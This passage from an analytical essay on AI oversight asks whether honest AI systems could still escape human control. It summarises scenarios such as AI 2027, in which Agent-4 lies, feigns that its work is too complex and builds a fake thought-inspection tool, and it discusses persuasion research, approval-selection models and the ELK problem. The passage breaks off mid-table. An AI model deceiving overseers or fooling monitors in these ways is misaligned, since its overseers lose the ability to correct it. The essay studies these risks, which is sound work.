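In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano sketched a version with less deceit. He thought that even in a typical failure, people would have solved enough of the alignment problem that, for a long time, AI systems wouldn't corrupt cameras or kill anyone. Videos of the world would still look fine after things had gone wrong, and people would have to grapple with facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem. This could be a story without a lie, but he doesn't say what such a fact might be.

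Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion, doubted that this situation could last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and largely reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would lose almost everything. Christiano expected that people would usually solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He agreed that if they didn't, a takeover by robots would soon follow, perhaps in about a year.

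### When the system claims to be too complicated

In *AI 2027*, people really can't understand the AI, but it also lies to them. In spring 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain has Agent-3, an AI that writes code better than any human. Agent-3 flatters its users with white lies, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Training makes such incidents rarer, but Agent-3 is honest mainly about things researchers can check, and they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

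People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in a day. Staff are sceptical about deferring to it at first, but become less so as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. That record is a good reason to trust it with more short-term decisions, but a much weaker reason to trust it with decisions whose effects are hard to judge. On those decisions, its habit of telling people what they want to hear limits its usefulness.

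Agent-4 arrives in September, and its copies do a year's work every week. OpenBrain's staff can now "barely follow along", and the scenario compares them to the company's board of directors. Boards regularly approve work they don't understand in detail, but they can usually hire people who do. OpenBrain's best available inspector is Agent-3, and Agent-4 can make itself look good to Agent-3.

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 is secretly working against the company that uses it. Researchers find suspicious evidence, but in the race ending a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. When people ask about its research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations, because people might use a clear one to bring it under control. A footnote adds that some of the research really is too complicated. People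 can't tell which parts those are.

Its successor, Agent-5, lets people read all of its real code, since faking it would be too risky, but they can't understand it. It also builds a fake tool for inspecting AI systems' thoughts, which is accurate in every test and then wrongly classifies Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. Politicians and officials find Agent-5 better than any human at explaining complicated issues, so they may well understand the reasons it gives them, but they don't know what it leaves out. By mid-2028 they almost always accept its recommendations, and in 2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone.

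The ending could not happen this way if the systems were honest. The evidence against Agent-4 was only circumstantial when the committee voted, and a truthful answer about its aims might easily have changed the two votes needed to stop it.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside specialists, who isolate old copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions. Every copy claims that its methods are too complicated for people to understand, but when the specialists press for details, the copies contradict one another. The methods turn out to be complicated but not completely beyond human understanding. Overseers therefore have good reason to test a system's claim that nobody could follow its explanation, since that claim may itself be a lie.

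OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can mostly follow. As a result, it makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 still has bad aims, but people can see them by reading its thoughts, and this helps them build Safer-2, which has good aims. After that, people again come to understand less and less of what is happening. Safer-3 is less transparent, but researchers accept the safety case for it (a structured argument that it is safe) and let it design Safer-4. AI systems write most of the safety case and the tests for Safer-4. The systems tutor staff at their screens, but the staff keep falling further behind. Some beg for a delay, but the company goes ahead because its Chinese rival is close.

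The President's choices are easier to understand. Safer-3 explains his three options: do nothing, race against China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. Safer-4 later negotiates a secret bargain with the Chinese system and accurately reports the whole discussion to the White House. The President can understand the bargain, but he depends on AI systems for the argument that each country can check the other's compliance.

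China's leaders also have an adviser with good results, reassuring test results and a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy, so their evidence looks much like the American government's. But their adviser, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and betrays them. The Americans have one advantage, because their researchers could read the thoughts of Safer-1 and Safer-2. By the time they approve Safer-4, though, they rely on a series of arguments that they can't fully check to connect it to that earlier evidence. Even the American system is not open with everyone, because the government releases a smaller version to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve people's feelings about AI.

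### What a story can establish

The stories about the earring, the metahumans, the production web and the fusion generator contain no lies. In Asimov's, people hand over control without any deceit, and the evasion comes later. Both of Christiano's stories depend on deceit, as do the race ending and the Chinese side of the slowdown ending.

None of the four honest stories goes all the way from a truthful explanation, through approval, to lost control. The earring doesn't give reasons, Chiang's scientists don't approve anything, and Critch's companies hardly explain themselves. The fusion generator puts a dangerous weapon within reach of other people, which is a disaster but not an AI takeover. The American side of the slowdown ending comes closest, because the staff get honest lessons they can't keep up with and let the system proceed. A few people are still in charge of the AI systems at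 the end, but only because Safer-4 happens to have good aims.

If we grant its assumptions, a coherent story is enough to refute the claim that people could lose control only to a liar. But an earring that is right by magic is a big assumption. A story also can't show that its events are likely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. Christiano likewise writes in his 2019 essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The general danger may still be considerable, because there could be many other ways to reach the same outcome. Wei Dai listed five further scenarios in the comments, and worried that one vivid story would make readers forget the rest.

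*AI 2027* calls its own task impossible. It defends the attempt by arguing that a complete picture makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that others can later check concrete predictions. When the scenario was published, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans in general ability, but its median estimates were somewhat later.

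Authors also decide which questions their characters fail to ask. In Critch's story, nobody gets a direct answer from a company's software about how much drinking water will be left in twenty years, and the user in the fusion generator story never mentions bombs.

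## Could people stay safe by asking an honest system the right questions?

In the fusion generator story, from John Wentworth's short essay *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), a single question would have prevented the disaster. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, thinks questions would not usually work this well, because people don't know what to ask. If questions did usually work, an honest system would be fairly safe, because people could ask about whatever worried them and believe the answers.

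### The generator and the bomb

A user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor of GPT-3, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works. He puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have said yes, but nothing in his request prompted it to mention this. Eventually other people work out how to do it, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

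Wentworth points out that nobody can take back published information. Some people hope to make AI safer by limiting it to actions that people can undo, but such an AI couldn't tell anyone anything, so it would be useless. He adds that people don't fully know what they want and can't foresee all the effects of a change. They usually lose only a little money or time as a result. Someone who buys a sofa that won't fit through the door sends it back. With a powerful AI, the same person could make a huge, permanent change with just as little foresight.

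A table saw also relies on its user for safety, and this mostly works because anyone can see what the blade would do to a hand. But people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, and those are the problems where they are least likely to see the dangers. Wentworth compares the user to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw, and concludes that a system is not safe if its safety relies on people asking the right questions. He would prefer a system more like the saws that stop when the blade touches skin. The designers of those saws planned for the danger so that users don't have to think of it every time. The designers of an AI would still need to ask some of the right questions at the start.

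In a later discussion, Wentworth agreed that the story hardly needs an AI. A man who spent years inventing the generator alone could make the same mistake. The version with GPT-N is more hopeful in one respect, because the user could have got the answer from GPT-N, whereas the inventor has nobody to ask.

Some readers doubted the details. One pointed out that a bomb builder would need more than a design, including materials and a great deal of electricity, which governments watch for. Another questioned whether GPT-N would know about the danger at all, since a system that imitates human writing learns from what people publish. If 99 out of 100 people who invent such a generator notice the danger and keep quiet, and the hundredth publishes without noticing it, the system learns to write plans like his, without the warning.

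The story is also dated. In 2020, GPT-3 simply continued whatever text people gave it. Companies now train their assistants to point out obvious hazards, so a good one would probably mention the bomb without being asked. The story is more worrying if the developers never thought of the danger either.

### Accidents, misuse and consent

One commenter objected that nothing is perfectly safe, so what matters is how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Knives, for example, aren't unacceptable just because nobody would give one to a baby. Wentworth replied with a story about a bomber whose identical flap and landing gear levers were side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He blames the cockpit's design more than the pilots, because leaving a danger to users creates a new chance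 of an accident with every use, while designers only have to get it right once.

The commenter found this clearer but still thought it too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them. If people make 1,000 risky requests a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 years is about 95 per cent. If experience halves the risk of each request every year, the chance never rises above about 18 per cent, however long people carry on.

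But people have mostly learned from accidents that they survived. The pilots' mistakes led to the rubber wheel because other pilots were still flying. People could not use what they learned from an accident that took away their power to make corrections. They would have to learn from near misses and smaller accidents of the same kind, and there may not be any. Another comment in the thread imagines a cockpit with many switches, where somebody writes down a combination that extends the flaps. The combination always does this, but between four and five on Thursdays, it also retracts the landing gear if one other switch is in the wrong position. Pilots could land safely many times without discovering this.

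Several readers thought the story was about misuse, not misalignment, since GPT-N did what the user asked. One suggested that companies should keep powerful models private, limit what the released ones can do, and make them hard to retrain for dangerous work. This would help against someone who wants a bomb, but not against the well-meaning user in the story, who might well be among the few people with access. Another reader proposed letting only the designers use the system and having them ask it how to solve alignment. Someone replied that the designers wouldn't know which questions to ask to check the solution either.

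The readers are right that the generator doesn't lead to an AI takeover, but a similar mistake could. Suppose a government asks an honest system to run its power grid more cheaply. The system does so, and the government closes the old control rooms because nobody uses them. Ten years later, people can no longer run the grid without the system. Officials could have learned this from the system at any time during those years, but none of them asked.

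One commenter proposed that the system check the user's understanding instead of relying on him to ask. It would help only if it believed that he wanted something and understood its implications. In the story, it would keep talking to him until he understood what the plans would do to society. The commenter preferred this to a system that infers people's values and decides for them, since such a system might infer the wrong values, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate people.

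The proposal works well for the generator, because anyone can quickly understand that other people could make bombs from the plans. The system would also need a rule for users who understand this and don't mind. The proposal works less well when the user can't understand the implications. The system must then either refuse, which leaves people without help on the problems where they most want it, or accept some sign of understanding, like the signature of the haematologist's patient. *Consent across power differentials* points out that someone with a lot of control over another person can manipulate any sign that he is respecting their wishes, even without meaning to. For example, a babysitter can get a child to agree to almost any bedtime by choosing how and when to ask.

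### Asking what one would regret

People may not need to think of the dangers themselves if they can ask the system what to ask. In another discussion, a commenter expected a company with an honest superintelligence to begin with questions such as whether there is anything people would regret asking it, according to their own current values, and what they should add to every request to make sure that following its advice is good for them. The user in Wentworth's story could have asked whether he would regret publishing the plans, even if he had not thought of bombs.

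The words "current values" matter. The wearers of the whispering earring never regretted its advice, because following it had destroyed their ability to reflect. An honest system could therefore tell a new wearer that she would have no regrets, but if she asked whether she would object today to what she would become, it would have to say yes.

One reply is that the right question doesn't help people who can't evaluate the answer. Suppose a user asks about bombs, and the system says that the design is safe and gives forty pages of physics to support this. If he can't follow the physics, he knows little more than before. Wentworth agreed and added that people who ask for a list of questions have the same problem, because they can't tell whether the list is good. They might trust it because its questions about subjects they know are sensible. He compared this to noticing that a newspaper gets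 one's own subject wrong and then believing its other pages. He also pointed out that people can normally correct bad advice in the next round, but one round of malicious advice could leave them permanently unable to correct it.

This reply is much stronger against a system that might be lying than against one people have good reason to think is honest. If a friend who has never lied to me says the ice is too thin to walk on, I don't need to understand ice to stay off it. The user didn't need the physics to act on "yes, easily". With an honest system, he would need the reasons mainly to catch mistakes. So the objection is partly about how people could know a system is honest, which depends on whether developers can train it to be honest about things they can't check.

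A second reply would apply even if everyone knew that the system was honest. It starts from the claim that every statement has some misleading effect. Listeners draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to say something, including why she said it and what else she would have mentioned if it were true. Some of those conclusions will be wrong. If an engineer tells a town that its dam can withstand an earthquake, the residents may rightly worry less about earthquakes, but they may also wrongly worry less about floods because they assume that she checked for those too. She could mention floods, but then they might make the same assumption about landslides.

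If so, a system can be honest but can't promise never to mislead. At most, it could promise not to mislead people in ways they consider important, and to keep that promise it would have to know what they consider important. The commenter who made this argument concludes that "never misleading" tacitly includes a requirement closer to alignment than to honesty. He also warns that people will be tempted to call any bad outcome deception after the event, even though the outcomes they like also involve false impressions that they didn't notice or care about.

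It is hard to prove that every statement must mislead somebody about something, but the argument depends only on a system being unable to rule this out. The question about regret has the same difficulty. A complete answer about the generator would include house fires, electric shocks, unemployed gas engineers, neighbours annoyed by the noise, and bombs. If bombs came 212th on the list, the user might never read that far. To put bombs at the top, the system would have to know that people care more about them than about the noise.

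However, the system wouldn't have to know much about human values. Almost everyone agrees that home-made nuclear weapons are worse than noisy neighbours, and a system could rank the two correctly while having a poor idea of what a good life is. It would need a better understanding of values when people disagree about whether they would regret an outcome, or haven't considered it, such as a world where nobody has to work. In those cases, what the system chooses to mention could influence what people decide.

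### Harm that the system never considers

A system can't report a danger that it hasn't considered. In 2022, Wentworth argued that an AI might kill everyone without thinking about killing them. People wiped out the Hawaii chaff flower without planning to, by building where it grew. He guesses that more than 99 per cent of the extinctions people cause happen this way. An AI might similarly change the environment for some enormous project and kill people as a side effect. Overseers who could read its thoughts would find no plan to kill anyone. To recognise the danger, they would have to work out the project's effects themselves.

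This is a good argument against relying on overseers who only watch for bad intentions. It is weaker against relying on overseers who ask questions, because a question can make a system consider something it had ignored. A builder who has never thought about the plants on his site may look them up if an inspector asks. Similarly, an honest system might never have considered whether its project would leave enough oxygen for people to breathe, but it could probably work out the answer if somebody asked.

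One participant in the discussion distinguished three ways a system's plan could kill people. The system might intend their deaths, perhaps to avoid being switched off. It might foresee the deaths and not care. Or it might not realise the plan would kill anyone, either because it was careless or because nobody could have predicted the deaths. Questioning an honest system would reveal any deaths it intended or foresaw, and might lead a careless one to reconsider its plan.

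A critic doubted that the oblivious kind of takeover is likely. People don't want AI systems to seize power, and they will try hard to notice if one does. If they failed to notice, he thought the most obvious explanation would be that the system was working to keep them from noticing, which would require it to think about them. He would ask the system, every five minutes if necessary, whether it was misaligned, whether people would lose power if they let it keep running, and whether they would be happy with the results of its latest proposal. He thought that in many cases a misaligned system could easily answer correctly before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

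Another critic argued that while people can still turn a system off, the easiest way for it to get more computers is to ask for them. People will want to know what the computers are for, and if the truth is that the system wants to develop a pathogen that would wipe out humanity, they will switch it off. If the system avoids asking and chooses a plan that takes more work, it must have a reason, probably that it expects people to object.

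Someone else made a similar argument, and Wentworth replied that the system might never consider the obvious plans. He compared this to his own planning, in which he doesn't consider a murder spree because he knows it would get him locked up. Training could leave an AI with habits that exclude whatever people notice and punish. Some of the remaining plans would do harm that people don't notice, and the system wouldn't distinguish these from harmless ones. The critic who made the argument about plans also considered this possibility. He thought such habits would arise because people switch off systems that choose the obvious plans, and he hoped overseers would notice this during training, but he admitted that their oversight might not be good enough.

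The disagreement is mostly about how much more capable the system is than people. Wentworth compares humanity to bears whose forest floods after somebody builds a dam. The bears can't work out that the dam caused the flood, and the builder has no need to think about them. He expects people to notice that something is wrong but not to know the cause, while a hundred groups shout a hundred explanations. But people, unlike the bears, could ask what was causing the problem, and the AI would tell them if it was honest and knew the cause. They might learn this too late to act, so the critics' case is strongest while people can still switch the system off.

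Wentworth made a better objection to asking the system whether people would be happy with the results. They might be happy only because they never notice some of the effects. For instance, a plan could slowly damage their memories, and they would report that everything was fine. The question could instead be whether they would be happy if they knew everything the system knows about the results. That would avoid this problem, but to answer, the system would have to predict their considered judgement of a world they have never seen.

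### What a short answer can settle

"Will this plan remove our ability to stop you?" is a better question than "Will we be happy with the results?" because the people asking it have already decided that they want to keep that ability and need only a fact from the system. If the answer is yes, they can reject the plan without understanding how it works. The same is true of asking whether the plan will poison the water supply, or whether anyone outside the government will be able to switch the grid off.

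A short answer doesn't settle whether people would be happy, whether a tax system is fair, or whether a city would be a good place to grow up. An honest "yes" only tells people what the system thinks. If they act on it without forming their own view, they have handed the decision to the system. A list of reasons wouldn't help much either if people couldn't weigh them.

Answering yes to "Can this design be turned into a bomb?" would not be enough to show that the design is too dangerous to use. With enough work, people can turn fertiliser into a bomb, and farmers still use it. Wentworth's user never thought to ask whether it would be easy, and to find out he would have had to ask how much money, skill and time it would take. The answer would still be short, but somebody would have to decide how difficult it must be to make the bomb before the design counts as safe enough.

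The question about stopping the system needs similar care. An honest system could truthfully say that its off switch works even if a president couldn't use it because hospitals would lose power. People would do better to ask whether they could stop the system within a day without many deaths, and whether it expects them to be willing to. They should also ask about the combined effect of its plans. Suppose that each of 20 plans in turn cuts the remaining chance that people could stop the system by 5 per cent. The system could truthfully say that no single plan removes their ability to stop it, although together the plans would reduce the chance to about 36 per cent of its original level.

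Even a well-worded question helps only if the system correctly predicts the plan's effects and reports what it predicts. People also have to ask before the plan becomes irreversible and be willing to act on an unwelcome answer. The leaders in Christiano's 2021 story might well have asked whether they were losing the ability to turn their machines off, heard that they were, and carried on because they feared China.

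## Can a harmful plan win approval through true statements alone?

Overseers could ask an honest system every question that matters, get true answers, and still approve a harmful plan because it appeals to them. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argues that this could happen if developers pick plans, or train the systems that write them, based on how much people approve of the results. No system would have to lie or want to manipulate anyone.

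### Picking the plan people like best

Steiner argues against a hopeful scenario in which AI systems propose plans, tell people truthfully where the plans lead, and let people decide. Developers train the systems on human approval so that they come up with plans worth approving. This training normally rewards deception too, since a lie can win approval. The hope is that if researchers could remove the deception, human approval would be a good enough test of a plan.

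Steiner thinks people are too easy to persuade, because true statements in the right order can convince them of too many things. Suppose a city needs a flood barrier and an AI writes 1,000 proposals, each accurate and each for a different design. Residents score them, and the city builds the highest-scoring one. Some proposals happen to begin with the riverside park on top of the barrier and mention on page 30 that the gates will jam unless someone dredges the river every winter. Nobody put the dredging on page 30 to hide it. But a proposal that begins with the dredging will probably score worse, so the winner is likely to begin with a park. If developers then train the AI on the scores, it will write more proposals like the winner. Similarly, experiments have found that training a model on approval can make its wrong answers more convincing.

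The residents may now believe that the barrier needs no maintenance, so the winning proposal is misleading even though its author was honest. Steiner concedes that someone could call this deception by the whole process of training and selection. The example also makes it harder to assume that the AI is honest, because an AI that can design a flood barrier can probably predict that residents won't reach page 30. If it leaves the dredging there for that reason, it is as dishonest as the teenager who told his father about his friends' smoking. Steiner's argument therefore works best for a system that has learned what wins approval without working out why.

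### What is wrong with a plan that people approve?

Steiner argues that a plan can be bad even if people know the facts and approve it, because approval at one moment is only one sign of what they value. Other signs include what they do, what they enjoy, how they bargain with each other, what they conclude after careful reflection, and whether they still approve later. These signs usually agree fairly well, but a process that selects strongly for approval can find plans on which they conflict.

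This answer is sensible, but it leaves open which sign should take precedence. For example, someone who approves of a plan to keep biscuits out of her house but keeps buying them may be right about the plan and mistaken to buy the biscuits.

People can approve a bad outcome. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and couldn't eat. Steiner gives more ordinary reasons for such mistakes. People forget to ask about an effect they would care about, judge a plan by respectable metrics that leave out much of life, or grow attached to the plan and explain its problems away. His examples can sound too obvious to fool anyone, partly because he has to point out the flaw in each one, which nobody does for the overseers.

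People can also approve a bad procedure for making later decisions. Suppose a government lets an AI revise its own goals every year based on what it has learned. Each revision might look reasonable, yet after fifty years the goals could have nothing to do with the original ones. Steiner compares this to rivers flowing into the Atlantic, where it is very hard to tell which river the water came from. Similarly, if a procedure would lead people with very different values to the same final goals, it has probably lost most of what those people cared about.

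The comparison isn't decisive, because people with different beliefs about the distance to the Moon should eventually agree. Anyone who thinks there are moral facts to discover might expect values to converge too. But approving a procedure carries a special risk of takeover, since people may have no further decisions to approve afterwards.

Steiner admits that he is attacking a straw man, because no faction in AI safety plans to eliminate deception and then simply optimise for approval. He complains that many people put too much faith in human oversight, for instance in auditing a possibly dangerous AI before releasing it. He concedes that many people with an honest AI would only use it to improve their own lives a little, and that others would use it recklessly without asking it anything useful.

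### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, made a similar argument in 2014. He imagines an evil superintelligence that people have managed to confine. It can only design future worlds, show them to people, and supply a way to create any world they accept. It has to do all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible to everyone who inspects it but contains terrible suffering where nobody will look. The suffering can go unnoticed because people have only a limited set of questions and measurements for inspecting a world, and a whole world is far too complicated for those to cover.

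This AI isn't really honest, since it arranges the world to give people a false impression. But Armstrong then drops the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection might find one. He admits there may be many more good worlds than siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the suffering and something to conceal it.

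He is also worried about "marketing worlds", in which everything serves to impress an inspector, even though no evil is hidden. People in a happy world don't spend all day announcing how happy they are, so a world full of puppets that do nothing else might get a higher score.

Armstrong suggests searching less hard. People could choose at random among worlds they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one. They could also limit themselves to, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33.6 million possible futures. He thinks that is too few to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions switches on an AI that optimises for passing inspection. One reader objected that accepting a lower score doesn't by itself make a world better in the ways the inspection misses.

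### A model of selection

Whether picking the most approved plan is a mistake depends on the kind of errors people make. Suppose an overseer picks the plan she approves of most out of 1,000. Her approval of each plan is V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is her error. V and X are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, so an average plan has a value of 0.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If value V and error X both have a standard deviation of 1, approval has a standard deviation of √2, and the winner's approval is about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in approval, so about half of the winner's approval, 2.3, is real value. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, the winner's approval is about 10.2. Value then accounts for a tenth of the variance in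 approval, so the winner's value is about 1.0 and its error about 9.2.

| Number of plans | Standard deviation of error | Expected value of chosen plan | Expected error | Chance that it is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 5% |

With the larger errors, the overseer greatly overestimates the value of the plan she picks. She still does better than by picking at random, and better still with a million plans to choose from. This counts against the strong claim that selecting hard for approval is bound to end badly. If she knows how large her errors usually are, she can correct for them by dividing the chosen plan's approval by ten, which gives an expected value of about 1.

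### Rare but enormous errors

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the overseer overrates one plan in ten by more than 10 points, one in a hundred by more than 100, and one in a thousand by more than 1,000. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error will typically be over 1,000 and hundreds of points bigger than the next, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3, so she will almost always pick the plan with the largest error. The expected value of that plan is close to 0, about the same as that of a plan chosen at random.

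Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem in the training of language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An earlier version of their result applies directly to the model above. If X has heavy tails, and they are sufficiently heavier than those of V, then the expected value of a plan with approval of at least t falls back towards the average as t grows:

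E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If X has light enough tails, as a normal distribution does, and V is also normal, the expected value keeps growing instead.

In the 2024 paper, developers train a model on a reward learned from human judgements, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the best policies arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about those models, but many real-world quantities have heavy tails, and future rewards might too.

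"Catastrophic" here only means that selection does not improve the outcome on average. As long as value and error are independent, the chosen plan is on average no worse than a random one. That is little reassurance if the plans come from a very powerful system and most of them would be dangerous.

### Plans that people understand least

How badly an overseer misjudges a plan depends largely on how well they understand it. An engineer might misjudge a flood barrier slightly, and a resident might misjudge it a lot. If the design relied on physics neither had learned, their approval might depend mostly on how well the proposal was written.

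More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. Averaging the scores of nine such reviewers would cut the standard deviation of the error from 3 to 1 and raise the winner's expected value from 1.0 to 2.3. But if all nine lack the same concept, they will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging their scores may hardly improve on using a single reviewer.

The model's weakest assumption is that value and error are independent. Ambitious plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 plans are modest, with value and error both having a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are so ambitious that the overseer can't follow them. Each has a value of −5, and her error about it has a standard deviation of 10. She isn't biased in their favour, since on average she correctly rates them at −5. But her errors are so large that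 about 84 per cent of the time at least one of the ten looks better than every modest plan, and she picks an ambitious one. The expected value of her choice is about −3.8, far worse than a random pick.

This version supports Steiner much better. Choosing by approval now favours the plans that the overseer understands least, even though nobody has said anything false about them. She could avoid this mistake if she knew which plans she couldn't follow and refused to be impressed by them. But she would then have to turn down any good ones among them, and she may have wanted the AI's help mainly with problems she didn't understand.

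### Does AI persuasion depend on false claims?

The argument also requires that true statements can be persuasive enough to win approval for something bad. There is now good evidence that AI systems are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with about 8 points for elite debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21p,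 compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

The effect doesn't seem to have depended on false claims. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. But these are correlations, and the experiments didn't test an AI limited to true claims.

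The AI systems' advantage depended heavily on speed and length. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to roughly human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Overseers might therefore protect themselves by insisting on short, slow explanations, although this won't work for a plan that makes 10,000 linked changes to a power grid. Most of the effect on people's opinions also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again five to ten months later.

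Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of true statements more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. When the researchers allowed the model to lie, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.55 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by about 11 points.

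So the rule removed over half of the effect, partly because the model failed to make the case for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. In these cases, it often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When the model did make the case, it was still 64 per cent as persuasive as before. Some of its claims were false (the fact-check rated 5.9 per cent false, down from 22.8 per cent), but belief rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering, or using true statements to mislead, for example by leaving out context.

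A comparison of newer models also suggests that lying isn't essential to persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points with about 41 per cent of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 points with 89 per cent false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it believed them less afterwards.

Other experiments suggest that falsehood plays a larger role in persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared AI systems with people paid to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both beat the humans at leading people to wrong answers, but only Claude also beat them at leading people to right ones.

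In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that always argued for the wrong answer. The adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time when they never learned the right answers, and 21 per cent of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation. This is weak evidence about persuasion by true statements alone, because most of the questions were about subjects such as physics and probability, where it is probably hard to defend a wrong answer without saying something false. An adviser arguing for a plan for a country's economy would have much more room to mislead people with true statements.

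A system that misleads with true statements because someone told it to persuade people of a falsehood isn't honest, so these experiments don't quite test Steiner's claim. His claim requires true facts to come out slanted when nobody intends to mislead. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) come closer in *JANUS*. They asked 12 model configurations to summarise 160 decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Sometimes they also gave the model an institution's goal, such as increasing sales, without telling it to mislead anyone.

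When the models had a goal to promote, they still included about 98.5 per cent of the unfavourable facts, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe them more warmly. They might write that a product costs "just" $8,900. Giannouris and colleagues measured changes in the summaries but not their effect on readers' decisions. Their models also had a goal, whereas the AI in the flood barrier example had only learned what people like.

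Correcting false claims can undo their effect on people's beliefs. After GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory with no rule about accuracy, its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation, and people's belief in the theory fell to slightly below where it had started. A misleading account made only of true statements would be harder to correct, because it has no false claim to point to. Someone would have to know what context was missing and explain why it mattered in terms the overseers could follow.

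## Can a system be trained to be honest about what its trainers cannot check?

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that the system is honest. Developers would have to train it to be honest, and training rewards answers that a person or an automatic test judges to be good. But overseers most need honesty where nobody can judge the answer, such as on whether a new power grid will still let people switch the system off in ten years. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-3 was honest mainly about things its trainers could check.

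Researchers call the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally, whether or not it reports it. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example. If someone asks a language model what happens when you break a mirror, it may answer that you get seven years of bad luck. If they then ask whether this is true, the same model may well answer that it's a superstition. It has the right answer but doesn't give it at first, because its developers trained it to continue text, and text about broken mirrors often mentions bad luck.

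### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and a huge number of locks, traps and other devices, which are too complicated for its owners to operate. The owners train an AI model to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. They then use a program to search through many sequences and pick the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

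Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The owners can't tell from the video which has happened, but the model probably can, because it could only predict what the camera would show by working out that someone would tamper with it. So the owners would like to ask the model whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

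The developers add a second output to the model, called a reporter, which answers questions and can use everything the model has computed. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened. They hope it will also answer correctly in hard cases.

The reporter might learn to answer honestly, since the model already represents where the diamond is and the reporter only has to put this into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of reporter the direct translator. But a reporter could also work out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and give that as its answer. They call this kind the human simulator.

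| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
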